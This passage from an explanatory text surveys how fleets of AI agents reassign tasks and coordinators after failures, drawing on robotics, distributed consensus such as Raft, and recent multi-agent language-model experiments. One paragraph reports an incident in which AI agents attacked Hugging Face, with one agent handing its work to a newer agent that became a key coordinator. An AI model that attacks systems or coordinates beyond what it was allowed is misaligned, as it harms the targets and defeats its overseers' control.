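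If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this, announce the task again and award it to another node. No single failure stops all the auctions, because any node can run one. A manager's failure is harder to handle, because its contractors have no node to report to until another takes over its contracts. Smith argued from its design that the method is reliable, but did not report trials in which nodes failed.

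Identical agents would all submit the same bid if bids described only ability, so useful bids describe what differs between agents, such as workload, remaining budget or files already read. An agent that has just spent half an hour reading the payment code is a better choice for a bug in that code than a fresh copy. However, the manager has to rely on these descriptions, and an agent may be wrong about its own state. Auctions also take many messages. Announcing one task to a fleet of 200 could bring 199 replies, which is why Smith let only idle nodes bid, and only on one task at each opportunity.

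### Response thresholds

Some allocation methods need no claims or bids at all. In 1996, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg proposed a formula for the way ants and other social insects divide their work. The chance that an idle worker takes up a task in a given period is

P = s²/(s² + θ²),

where s is the demand for the task and θ is the worker's threshold. In a fleet, s might be the number of changes waiting for review. When s is 10, an agent with a threshold of 5 starts reviewing with probability 0.8, and an agent with a threshold of 20 does so with probability 0.2. The low-threshold agent becomes the usual reviewer although nobody appointed it.

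If that agent dies, unreviewed changes pile up and the other agents become more likely to respond. The agent with a threshold of 20 responds with probability 0.5 when 20 changes are waiting and 0.8 when 40 are. Nobody has to detect the failure, but the queue has to grow to four times its former length before the second agent responds as readily as the first one did. Edward Wilson found a similar pattern in *Pheidole* ants in 1984. When small workers became scarce in a colony, the large workers took on more of the small workers' usual duties.

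The method works less well when all the thresholds are equal. If 200 idle agents have a threshold of 20 and ten changes are waiting, 40 agents on average will start reviewing. Raising the threshold to about 141 reduces the average to one, but no agent responds in about 37% of periods, and two or more respond in about 26%. This variation may be acceptable for work that many agents can share, such as searching documents, but not for a role that only one agent should hold.

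### Robots that lose patience

In 1998, Parker, in *ALLIANCE*, described a control system for small robot teams that combines growing demand with messages about who is doing what. Each robot keeps a number for every task, called its motivation, and starts the task when the number crosses a threshold. Parker calls the rate at which the number grows *impatience*. It is high while nobody is doing the task and low while another robot reports working on it. At each moment t,

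m(t) = [m(t − 1) + impatience] × (four factors, each 0 or 1).

The factors reset the motivation to zero if the robot's sensors show that the task no longer needs doing, if the robot is busy with another task, if it hears for the first time that a particular teammate has started this one, or if it has given the task up. Each teammate can cause only one reset by starting the task, so a robot that keeps starting it and failing can't keep the others away forever. A robot gives up an unfinished task (called *acquiescence*) after a set time if another robot has started it, and after a second set time even if none has.

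Suppose the threshold is 100 and a robot's motivation grows by 10 a minute for a task that nobody is doing and by 2 a minute for one that a teammate is doing. Robot A starts a task and announces it. If A breaks down after five minutes and B waits two more before treating its silence as a failure, B's motivation has reached 14 and starts growing by 10 a minute. B takes over about 15.6 minutes after A started. Suppose instead that A has a dirty camera and achieves nothing, but keeps reporting that it is working. If B accepts these reports for at most 20 minutes, its motivation is 40 when it stops accepting them, and it takes over after 26 minutes.

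The second case matters for language-model agents. The agent that waited 81 turns for a reply would have lost its task under this rule, because its reports would have stopped counting. But B needs some evidence of whether the task still needs doing. Parker notes in *Adaptive Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams* that this evidence can come from a program variable as well as a physical sensor, so in a software fleet it could be the number of failing tests.

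Parker contrasted ALLIANCE with the contract net. She argued that auction schemes usually assume that the winner will eventually finish its task, or that an outside monitor will report it if it doesn't. ALLIANCE loses some efficiency by not dividing the work in advance, and she suggested that combining the two approaches might offer the advantages of both.

Her experiments used three small wheeled robots, called GREEN, BLUE and GOLD, in a laboratory version of a waste clean-up. The team had to locate two spills, move each one to a collection point, and report progress at regular intervals from the room's entrance. When nothing went wrong, GREEN located the spills while the others waited. GREEN and BLUE then moved one spill each, and GOLD made the reports.

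In another run, Parker obstructed GREEN while it was locating the spills. BLUE's impatience grew until it took over, and GREEN gave up the task. BLUE used a less reliable search method because the sensors for the better one had failed in earlier runs. Parker also removed BLUE from the room while it was moving a spill. GOLD took over the spill, which left no robot to report progress, so GREEN and GOLD stopped work from time to time to report it. Removing GOLD instead had a similar effect. Parker chose these single runs from many as typical and did not compare the team with one that used another method. The runs show that roles can pass between robots without a coordinator, but not how efficient the method is.

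Parker also proved that the team will finish its job if at least one robot can do each task, robots make progress when they work, and their actions never add to the work remaining. A task then stays unfinished only if every robot able to do it has failed, so in a fleet of identical agents, one survivor would be enough. The last condition is the doubtful one for software. Carlini's agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones, and a team that does this can work indefinitely without finishing.

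### The same rule gives the same choice

Parker's robots were all of one type, but wear had made their abilities differ, and their rates of impatience differed too. Identical agents with equal rates of impatience and the same information would all cross the threshold at the same moment. The same problem can arise outside ALLIANCE. If 16 agents read the same list of 16 tasks and each picks the most urgent, they all pick the same one.

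In *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980), Dana Angluin proved that identical deterministic processors cannot in general elect a leader by exchanging messages if they have neither identifiers nor a source of randomness. In a ring of such processors running the same program in step, all start in the same state and send their neighbours the same messages. They therefore all receive the same messages and move to the same new state. This repeats in every round, so if one processor declares itself leader, all of them do so in the same round.

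The proof depends on the symmetry of the network. If one processor is a hub and the others connect only to it, the program can make the hub the leader because it has a different number of connections. In a ring, the processors need identifiers or randomness. If they have identifiers, the processor with the lowest one can lead. With randomness, 16 agents can each draw a number between one and a million, and the agent with the highest number can lead. The chance that any two draw the same number is about one in 8,000, and if two agents tie for the highest, they can draw again.

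Choosing tasks at random is less effective than it may seem. The chance that all 16 agents miss a given task is (15/16)¹⁶, or about 36%, so they cover 16 × (1 − 0.356), or about 10.3 tasks, on average. Language models do vary their output, but they do not choose evenly. Carlini observed that his agents usually picked whatever seemed the next most obvious problem. As an illustration, suppose each agent picks the same obvious task half the time and chooses evenly from the full list otherwise:

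| How 16 agents choose among 16 tasks | Average number of tasks covered |
|---|---|
| All follow one deterministic rule | 1 |
| Half the time the obvious task, otherwise at random | about 7 |
| Evenly at random | about 10.3 |
| Agent 1 takes task 1, agent 2 takes task 2, and so on | 16 |

Numbering the agents assigns every task, but the allocation is fixed, so if agent 7 dies, task 7 waits until the harness gives the number to another agent. A shared list from which agents claim tasks is more flexible because the store gives each task to the first agent to claim it, though agents that think alike will often try to claim the same one. Suppose 16 agents make their claims in simultaneous rounds, and those that lose try again. They need 136 attempts in total to share out 16 tasks if they always claim the first free one, but only about 24 if they choose uniformly at random among the free tasks.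 It is therefore better for the harness to supply the random choice than to ask the model for one, and for agents to claim a task before studying it.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a large practical trial of claiming. He had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler in Rust, from scratch and without internet access. Over two weeks, they produced about 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

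The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites. But it called GCC, a widely used compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its own tools for the last steps of producing a program were still unreliable. Even with every optimisation on, its output ran less efficiently than GCC's did with none.

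No coordinator assigned the work, and the agents could communicate only through the project's files. Each session began in a fresh container with no memory of earlier ones. The agent read the progress files, claimed a task with a lock file, did the work, merged it with the others' changes, and removed the lock. The harness then started a new session. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks, which a later session could read.

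With 2,000 sessions spread across 16 agents, each position in the fleet changed hands about 125 times, or once every two to three hours if all 16 ran throughout. So the fleet routinely handed work to an agent with no memory of it. Recovery from a crash would have used the same procedure, except for the abandoned lock and any work the crashed agent had not yet shared. Carlini did not report how often sessions failed, so the trial does not show how well recovery worked.

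Carlini gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler itself faster, and another worked on the efficiency of the code the compiler produced. A fourth criticised the design from the standpoint of a Rust developer and restructured the code, and a fifth wrote documentation. This part of the allocation was fixed, since he chose the roles himself. The agents still ran the same model, so a different prompt was enough to turn a general worker into a specialist.

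Carlini also saved testing time with a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, so it could tell when a change had broken something, but the samples differed between agents. If the samples were independent, 16 samples of 10% would cover about 81% of the tests.

Early in the project, the work was easy to divide because the test suites contained hundreds of separate failures and each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program to compile. The fleet then got stuck on the Linux kernel because compiling it was one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents were no more useful than one, and the lock files did not help because there was only one task to lock.

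Carlini used GCC to solve the problem. A new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it failed, the test moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again. When a single file among 1,000 is at fault, halving the number of possible files each time finds it in about ten attempts. Because each agent tested a different random set of files, the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

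Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together. A random tenth of the files contains both files in a given pair only about 1% of the time, so small samples usually miss these bugs. The agents needed a separate search to find such pairs.

Carlini did not run the project with a single agent, with a coordinator, or with 16 agents running different models, so the experiment does not show whether the lack of a coordinator helped or hurt. He did try the same project with earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile large real projects, which suggests that much of the success came from the model. Carlini also put most of his own effort into the tests and the agents' environment. When the agents all got stuck on the kernel, he himself found a way to split the work.

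### Language-model systems that change roles

Most systems of language-model agents are no better at reorganising themselves. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing systems largely cannot use the diagnosis of a failure to change their structure, for example by revising roles. Many systems make some choices during a run. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for instance, decides at each step which helper acts next. But its helpers have different tools, so the one that browses the web cannot simply hand its role to the one that writes code.

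Two systems from 2023 go further by changing which agents take part during a run. AgentVerse recruits agents with different expert roles, evaluates their results, and can change the group's membership before the next round. DyLAN has a language model rank the agents' answers and drops the weaker agents from later rounds. Both systems make these changes in response to poor answers. Their original evaluations measured how well the groups solved problems, but did not test what happens when an agent disappears unexpectedly mid-task.

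Zhou and colleagues' experiments came closer, but they disrupted messages between agents that were still running, so no agent had to take over a role. Parker's robots therefore remain better evidence on reassignment after a sudden loss than these language-model systems, even though there were only three of them and their tasks were simple.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run: kill the holder of a randomly chosen role at a random step, then compare the results of leaving the role empty, giving it to an agent that is already running, and starting a fresh copy in it. Software fleets can usually start a fresh copy, which robot teams rarely can. An existing agent may already know the project, but it has to leave its current work, and much of its history is unrelated to the new role. A fresh copy has neither problem, but it must read the handoff from the beginning, and it needs spare budget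 and capacity at the model provider.

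## Replacing a failed coordinator

When a worker fails, its task goes back to the pool and the other agents carry on, but when a coordinator fails, the fleet loses the plan for the job, the record of which agent is doing what, and the authority to assign work, approve results and spend money. A new coordinator can ask each worker what it is working on to help rebuild the record. The workers know much less about the plan, since each has seen only its own brief. Their reports also cannot settle who holds the authority, so the fleet needs a rule that leads every member to the same answer.

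Without a rule for choosing a single replacement, two agents may notice that the coordinator has stopped responding and both take over. They might then assign the same work on the payment code to different agents. The old coordinator may also have been slow rather than failed, in which case it resumes giving orders.

### Electing a leader in Raft

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a widely used procedure for avoiding such conflicts. Raft is designed for a small group of servers that keep identical copies of a log, an ordered list of decisions. One server, the leader, adds entries to the log and the others copy them. In a fleet, an entry might read "task 212 to agent 17".

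Raft divides time into numbered terms. Each term begins with an election and has at most one leader.

1. The leader sends regular heartbeats. A member that receives none for a set period, called the election timeout, assumes that the leader has gone.
2. That member adds one to its term number, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
3. Each member votes for at most one candidate per term, normally the first to ask, and saves its vote to disk before replying.
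4. A candidate with votes from a majority of the full group becomes leader. Its heartbeats stop the others from starting elections.
5. If nobody wins, the candidates wait and try again in a new term.

If all the members had the same timeout, they would tend to become candidates at the same moment and split the vote by voting for themselves, much as identical agents all pick the same task. Raft therefore has each member draw its timeout at random, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds. Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-server group under conditions that encouraged split votes. Without randomness, the group consistently took more than ten seconds to elect a new leader. With 5 milliseconds of random variation, the median time was 287 milliseconds, and with 50 milliseconds of variation, the slowest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds. They had first tried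 ranking the candidates, as one might with numbered agents, but each correction created new special cases.

Every message carries the sender's term number. A member rejects any request with a number lower than its own, and a leader that learns of a higher term steps down. The term number protects the leader's role just as a fencing token protects a task.

The new leader also needs the old one's decisions. A leader treats an entry as committed, meaning final, once a majority of the members have stored it. Members refuse to vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than their own. Suppose that in a group of five, leader A commits an assignment by storing it on A, B and C, and then crashes. If D stands for election without that entry, B and C refuse, and D gets at most two votes. Only B or C can win, and both have the assignment. This protects only committed entries, so the coordinator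 should commit an assignment before it sends the worker a brief.

### When the group splits three and two

Suppose A leads a group of five agents in term 4, and a network fault then cuts A and B off from C, D and E.

| Stage | A and B | C, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| The network splits | A still leads in term 4, and B receives its heartbeats | No heartbeats arrive |
| A timeout runs out | No change | C stands in term 5 and wins with three votes of five |
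| Each leader makes a decision | A stores it on two members and cannot commit it | C stores it on three members and commits it |
| The network recovers | A learns of term 5 and steps down, and C's log replaces A's uncommitted entry | C still leads |

For a while, A and C both act as leader, but in different terms, and only C can commit decisions. The majority must be counted out of all five members. If a majority of the reachable members were enough, A could commit decisions with two votes out of two while C did so with three out of three. If the split had left A, B and C together, A would have continued to lead, and D and E would have held elections that neither could win.

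A group of 2f + 1 members can survive f crashes, because the remaining f + 1 members are a majority. Two candidates cannot both win the same term, because two majorities would require at least 2f + 2 votes and each member votes only once per term. Adding a fourth member to a group of three does not let it survive a second crash, because a majority of four is three. If three of five members crash, or the network splits the five into groups of two, two and one, no candidate can win, and the group stops making decisions until a majority can communicate again.

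The argument assumes that members do not lie. If C votes for both A and E in term 5, A wins with the votes of A, B and C, and E wins with those of C, D and E. An honest member could cause the same conflict if it restarted and forgot its first vote, so Raft saves each vote to disk. A language-model agent that kept its vote only in its conversation history could forget it when the harness shortened that history.

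### Starting a new coordinator from a database

A fleet of 200 agents can replace its coordinator without having all 200 vote. Ongaro and Ousterhout write that large systems with a single leader typically use a separate replicated service to manage elections and store settings that must survive the leader's crash. A fleet can do the same by keeping its plan, assignments and leases in a database replicated with Raft across three or five ordinary servers, which also means it doesn't depend on a single database machine.

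The coordinator is then an ordinary agent with a lease on that role. When the lease lapses, the harness starts a fresh copy and gives it a higher token. The copy reads the plan, compares the recorded assignments with the workers' reports, and continues from there.

Suppose the coordinator fails once every 50 hours, its lease takes three minutes to lapse, and the new coordinator reads for four minutes before it assigns anything. If all 200 workers are idle for those seven minutes, the fleet loses 1,400 of its 600,000 agent-minutes, or about 0.2%. A standby coordinator that read every report as it arrived could save up to 800 agent-minutes, but running it would use 3,000. The standby is worthwhile only if the reading takes much longer, the coordinator fails more often, or the job has a tight deadline.

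A standby language model that reads the same reports as the original coordinator may still draw up a different plan. The database should therefore store the coordinator's decisions and the reasons for them, as well as the reports. Without the reasons, a new coordinator that finds an unassigned task cannot tell whether its predecessor overlooked the task or postponed it deliberately. Even with a complete record, the new coordinator will inherit any mistakes in the plan.

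A coordinator that is about to run out of budget can hand over while it can still answer questions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that during the incident one agent shared its accumulated work with a newer agent on the same task, which became a key coordinator. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* added that the first agent's computing budget was running down. Activity in the attack fell after the runs of all the coordinators that the investigators had identified ended, but a lack of useful results also contributed. For that reason, and because more than one model took part, the incident is not a clean test of how a fleet of identical agents copes with losing its coordinators.

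### A team of brokers

Another approach is to run several coordinators at once and let the survivors take over from any that fail. Kumar, Cohen and Levesque, in *The Adaptive Agent Architecture*, did this with brokers, agents that receive requests, find other agents able to handle them and pass the answers back. Each broker tells its teammates the name and address of every agent that registers with it. If a broker disappears, its teammates all try to contact the agents it served. Each of those agents accepts the first broker to reach it and refuses the rest. The successful broker then tells its teammates, and they stop trying. If the team falls below a set size, a surviving broker asks another agent to start a new broker.

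The design required a change to the theory of teamwork. In earlier versions, members were committed to each other as individuals, so the joint commitment ended when one of them left. The brokers are instead committed to the team, which can outlast any of its members. Kumar, Cohen and Levesque compare such a team to the New York Yankees, who would still be a team if the club traded every player. Similarly, a worker in a fleet that addresses its report to "the coordinator" does not have to know which agent holds the role.

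*Towards a Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent System Architecture*, by Kumar and Cohen, describes tests in which one agent sent a steady stream of requests to another through eight brokers. Kumar and Cohen killed the brokers one at a time, and the system kept answering requests as long as one broker was left. Response times rose sharply only for requests in progress when a broker died. When nothing was failing, they found no statistically significant difference in average response time between running with the teamwork code and without it.

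The tests ran on one computer with no network connection, so a network split could not occur. The sender had to resend interrupted requests, and the system did not recover conversations that were under way. The tested version could keep a minimum of only two brokers running.

Eight brokers can survive seven crashes, whereas eight Raft members can survive only three. The brokers can do this because they do not need a majority, but in a network split, the brokers on each side would treat the others as lost and carry on. This does little harm when brokers only pass on requests, but it is dangerous when they make decisions that should happen once, such as paying a supplier or choosing between two conflicting designs. A fleet could therefore let a team of brokers route messages and reserve such decisions for a single coordinator with a lease.

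Kumar and Cohen also tested a broker that was working but overloaded. It normally answered in about 34 milliseconds. When requests arrived every 17 milliseconds, the queue grew and response times rose without limit. Response times returned to roughly normal when the broker refused new requests while the agent handling them was busy. Replacing an overloaded coordinator with an identical copy would not help, because the copy would inherit the same queue.

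### Software or language models

The harness can run an election in ordinary code, or the agents can choose a leader by discussion. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested the second method on networks of four to 16 agents. The agents exchanged messages with their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds, and then each had to state whether it was the leader. The group succeeded if exactly one agent said yes. No agent crashed or deliberately lied.

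Success ranged from 19% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 100% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 69% of these elections, but its results on all the coordination tasks fell to nearly zero in networks of 100. Across the tasks, some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents didn't tell their neighbours what strategy they were following. A few lines of code would succeed every time under these conditions, though newer models may well do better than those tested. Each agent had a unique name, so a program could pass on the alphabetically first name it had received, and every agent would know the winner in less than half the rounds allowed.

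Labelling agents can make an election slower and less likely to succeed. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran elections among nine to 25 agents from several model families. Each agent voted in every round and sent messages to two others, and a candidate needed at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. When the agents could see one another's model family, elections took about 1.4 times as many rounds and the agents generated about 1.8 times as much text. The success rate was 4% lower with nine agents and 15% lower with 25, relative to elections without labels. The agents formed groups along the labels even when the labels were false or were only colours. Identical agents would all share one family label, so they should not divide this way, but the result with colours suggests that team names might have a similar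 effect.

Speed is another reason to use ordinary software. Raft works only if members can exchange messages in much less time than the election timeout, and Ongaro and Ousterhout recommend about a tenth of it. An exchange between their servers took 0.5 to 20 milliseconds. If each vote had to wait for an agent's next step, and some steps took three minutes, the timeout would have to be about half an hour.

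The main argument for involving the language models is that ordinary software cannot easily judge a coordinator's work. Under Raft, a leader that sends its heartbeats on time keeps its position however poor its decisions are. The workers may notice that their assignments make no sense, and the harness can let them ask for a replacement. But agents can also vote for poor work, as in an example from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), where four of seven agents approve an elected leader's weak answer although better ones are available. Identical agents have the same abilities, so voting on merit is less useful than in a mixed group, and any copy with the full record is a reasonable choice. It therefore makes sense for agents to report a bad coordinator and for software to choose the next one and enforce the change.

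### Revoking the old coordinator's permissions

In Raft, members can reject an old leader because they all check the leader's term number. But a bank or code-hosting service checks only whether the caller has a valid password or access key. Giving the new coordinator a key does not cancel the old coordinator's key, so two agents may hold the same authority.

A former coordinator that keeps its permissions can still approve code changes, spend the fleet's budget, start new agents, and issue keys to others. It can do serious damage without intending to. Suppose it freezes for ten minutes and its successor starts 50 agents on new tasks. When the old coordinator resumes, it finds 50 agents that are not in its plan and may shut them down as errors.

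The harness should revoke the old coordinator's permissions before it grants any to the replacement. This briefly leaves the fleet without a coordinator, but it never has two. Ongaro and Ousterhout describe a similar choice when the membership of a group changes. Some systems disable the old membership before they enable the new one, and stop normal work in between. Raft keeps working through a transitional stage in which every decision needs a majority of both the old and the new members. A fleet cannot copy that method for a single coordinator, because the old one may be dead and unable to agree.

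Revocation is easiest if the coordinator never sees the keys. The gateway that checks fencing tokens can hold them, so that a single change in the database cuts off the old holder. If the coordinator has seen a password, somebody has to change it, because copies may remain in the coordinator's notes or messages. Some keys cannot be cancelled before they expire. If such a key has 15 minutes left, the harness must either wait 15 minutes before it appoints a successor or accept the risk of two coordinators. The harness also needs a list of the keys that the old coordinator issued to other agents, since cancelling the coordinator's own key may not cancel them.

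Even a member without authority can disrupt a group. In Raft, servers that have left the group stop receiving heartbeats, so they start elections with increasingly high term numbers and can repeatedly force the current leader to step down. To prevent this, Ongaro and Ousterhout have members ignore vote requests while they are still hearing from a leader. Workers in a fleet should similarly ignore instructions that lack the current coordinator's token. Starting a fresh copy as a worker is safer than reusing the old coordinator, because the old agent's history still contains the instructions to run the fleet.

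## Identical agents or specialised ones

A fleet that runs on one model can replace any failed member with a fresh copy. Many operators give this up by using an expensive model for planning and a cheaper one for everything else, or by dividing a job among agents built for different purposes. The designer of a fleet chooses separately whether the agents share a model, whether they share a role, and whether somebody fixes the roles before the run or the agents settle them during it. The research literature often presents a single choice between "homogeneous" and "heterogeneous" groups. Qi and colleagues, for instance, call a group heterogeneous if its agents run on different models or have different functions.

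These choices can be combined freely. The agents that wrote the C compiler all used the same model, but Carlini gave a few of them fixed, special roles through their prompts. Cursor has run planners and workers both on the same model and on different ones.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of dividing roles among agents that all ran the same model. A separate language model scored the results from 0.25 to 1. A group of 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.767 when one agent acted as coordinator and assigned every role. The group scored 0.875 when the agents worked in a fixed order, each reading the finished work of those before it and choosing its own role. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1-mini, agents scored 0.724 when they chose roles in order and 0.503 when they all chose at once. Dochkina attributes the low score to duplicated roles, which one would expect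 from identical agents that cannot see one another's choices.

The comparison with the coordinator is less clear, because agents that worked in order could build on one another's results, while the coordinator's workers ran in parallel and could not. The higher score may therefore have little to do with the freedom to choose a role. Working in order is also slow, because each agent must wait for all the earlier ones. In another test, free choice slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered the score of a weaker model, GLM-5, from 0.574 to 0.519. All the tasks were synthetic.

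Identical agents do not divide into roles very readily on their own. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put agents in a group chat to plan a project and told each one only its own name and the names of the others. Two language models labelled every message for behaviours such as taking the lead or agreeing. On a similarity measure where 1 means the agents showed the same mix of behaviours, eight copies of one model averaged 0.85 and a group of different models averaged 0.56. The study did not measure the quality of the plans, so it is unclear whether the mixed group's greater variety was useful.

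The mixed group also contained a model that the provider had withdrawn, so each call to it produced an error that the whole group could see. The other agents reacted in six of 21 runs. In eight of their 13 reactions they only noted the absence, and in the other five they took over the missing agent's work or shared it out. A fleet that relied on these reactions would usually have left the role empty, although El Kandoussi describes them as a degree of built-in fault tolerance. The group of copies had no failed member, so the experiment does not show whether identical agents would have done better.

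### Sharing the spares

The argument for identical agents is that any agent can take over any role. Each spare can then back up every role, so the fleet needs fewer spares than it would if each could fill only one.

Suppose a fleet has four roles, such as planner, coder, tester and reviewer, and each agent is available 90% of the time, independently of the others. If two agents are dedicated to each role, a role is empty only when both are out, which happens 1% of the time. All four roles are filled 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, of the time. If the eight agents are interchangeable, the fleet needs only some four of them to be available. The chance of that is

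P = Σ C(8, i) × 0.9ⁱ × 0.1⁸⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 4 to 8,

where C(8, i) is the number of ways to choose i agents from eight. This comes to 99.96%.

| Arrangement | Number of agents | Time with all four roles filled |
|---|---|---|
| One agent per role | 4 | 65.6% |
| Two dedicated agents per role | 8 | 96.1% |
| Interchangeable agents | 5 | 91.9% |
| Interchangeable agents | 6 | 98.4% |
| Interchangeable agents | 8 | 99.96% |

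Six interchangeable agents do better than eight dedicated ones. When two of the eight dedicated agents are out, there is a one in seven chance that they are partners, which leaves their role empty. The interchangeable fleet can lose any four agents.

The calculation depends on three premises: agents fail independently, they switch roles at little cost, and they are equally good at every role.

Whether agents fail independently matters most. Suppose each agent is still available 90% of the time, but 2% of the time an outage at their model provider takes down all eight. The interchangeable fleet then fills all its roles 98.0% of the time and the dedicated pairs 95.4%. The dedicated pairs leave a role empty just over twice as often as the interchangeable fleet, compared with about 90 times as often without the outages. Adding copies cannot raise the share of time with all roles filled above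 98%, nor does it help when an error in the shared model affects every copy.

However, interchangeable agents do not have to run on the same model. If four of the eight use a second provider with independent outages and a model that can handle all four roles, the figure rises to 98.8%.

Dochkina writes that an agent changes role "at zero switching cost", but did not measure this. Suppose an agent runs for nine hours on average and takes an hour to restore, which gives the same 90%. One of the four role holders then fails about every 135 minutes. If its lease takes three minutes to lapse and its replacement then spends four minutes reading, some role is empty for seven of those 135 minutes, or 5.2% of the time. Dedicated pairs leave a role empty only 3.9% of the time if both partners keep up with the work, because the surviving partner can carry on immediately. With these figures, shared spares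 are better only if a handover takes less than about five minutes. A fleet with slow handovers could keep a second agent informed about its most important role and share the remaining spares.

Identical agents meet the premise of equal skill, but they may all be poor at a particular role or needlessly expensive for it. *Dr. MAS* (2026) made a small controlled comparison of two versions of a system with a verifier, a search agent and an answering agent. In the first version, all three ran on a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. In the second, the verifier kept the larger model and the other two agents ran on one with 3 billion parameters. The second version performed nearly the same as the first, with a 31.6% lower response time and a 41.8% lower cost.

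The larger model can probably fill in for the smaller one, but not the reverse. If only the planner in the fleet of eight needs a strong model, two strong agents and six cheap ones fill all four roles 99.0% of the time, and nearly all the gaps occur when both strong agents are out. With three strong agents and five cheap ones, the figure is 99.9%, so most of the benefit of interchangeable agents is available without paying for eight strong ones.

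A mixed fleet also needs a way to give each role to the right agent. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) studied teams of different leading models that had no preset roles and organised themselves by discussion, and found that the teams failed to use their members' expertise. Having the harness assign roles by model is therefore safer than expecting the agents to choose roles themselves.

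### When more robots make a swarm less reliable

The calculation also assumes that a failed agent drops out, and research on robot swarms shows what can happen when it doesn't. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) analysed a swarm of identical robots that moves towards a beacon and surrounds it, as marine robots might contain an oil spill. Each robot broadcasts a short-range radio signal and turns back when it starts to lose touch with its neighbours. This keeps the swarm together without a leader.

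Winfield and Nembrini listed six ways a robot could fail and considered how each would affect five behaviours of the swarm. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. A robot that lost all power was the least harmful, because the others treated it as an obstacle and drove round it. The serious cases involved a robot that could no longer move but still transmitted. Its neighbours still treated it as a member and turned back to stay in contact, so one broken robot could hold the whole swarm in place.

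They also gave a simple formula for the reliability of a swarm of N robots:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ.

Here p₁ is the chance that a robot is stuck but still transmitting, and p₆ is the chance that it is completely dead. The swarm fails if any robot is stuck or if all of them are dead. Adding robots makes it more likely that at least one is stuck and less likely that all are dead. With p₆ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.001, reliability peaks at about 99.6% with three robots, then falls to about 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. Winfield and Nembrini warn against taking the optimum literally, because a few robots can't produce the behaviours they wanted and because the swarm sometimes pulled free of a stuck robot in their simulations.

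Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the effect with ten real robots. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, which moved the group towards the beacon. The method needed at least five robots. The researchers made one or two robots fail and timed how long the others took to leave them behind, running each case ten times.

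| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors, still signalling | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors, still signalling | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs of ten in which the swarm reached the beacon |

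One dead robot added a minute, which is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was more than two minutes. A robot with dead motors added over nine minutes, and sometimes a healthy robot stayed behind with it.

Bjerknes and Winfield then modelled larger swarms. A larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so the time it needs to leave a broken robot behind grows in proportion to its size, by about 88 seconds per robot. It also has more robots that can break during that time. New failures during one escape therefore grow roughly with the square of the swarm's size, while the number of failed robots it can tolerate, which they put at 10% of its members, grows only in proportion. If each robot runs for eight hours between failures, a swarm of ten can expect about 0.3 failures during an escape and can tolerate one. A swarm of 40 can expect about 4.6 and can tolerate four,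 and its modelled reliability is only about 0.5. Increasing the time between failures to 24 hours raises the size of the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to 70.

The limit of 10% comes from trials with ten robots, and the model treats every failure as the worst kind, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Bjerknes and Winfield also apply their reliability model only to tasks that the robots can do together but none could do alone. If each robot can do the job by itself, extra robots simply add capacity.

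Agents that summarise separate documents are in that position, and if one fails, the fleet loses only that agent's share of the work. Agents that edit one code base are closer to the swarm, since one that holds a lock or repeatedly breaks the shared code can delay all the others. In both cases the harness should cut off a partly failed agent completely, because the others can work around a missing agent more easily than one that misleads them.

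It may help to do this early. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tested a method for robot swarms that deals with gradual faults before they hinder the group. In almost all cases, it did at least as well as a method that waited for the fault to take effect. For a language-model agent, the equivalent might be a fresh start before a long history makes its work worse. Lin writes that Cursor's fleet still needed periodic fresh starts to keep agents from drifting off task.

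### Cursor's successive designs

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor came to divide its agents into planners and workers. The company first asked a single agent to build a web browser, but the agent lost track of the work and often declared success far too early. Cursor then tried several agents with equal roles. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task, and recorded its choice in the file, which it had to lock before making changes. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it.

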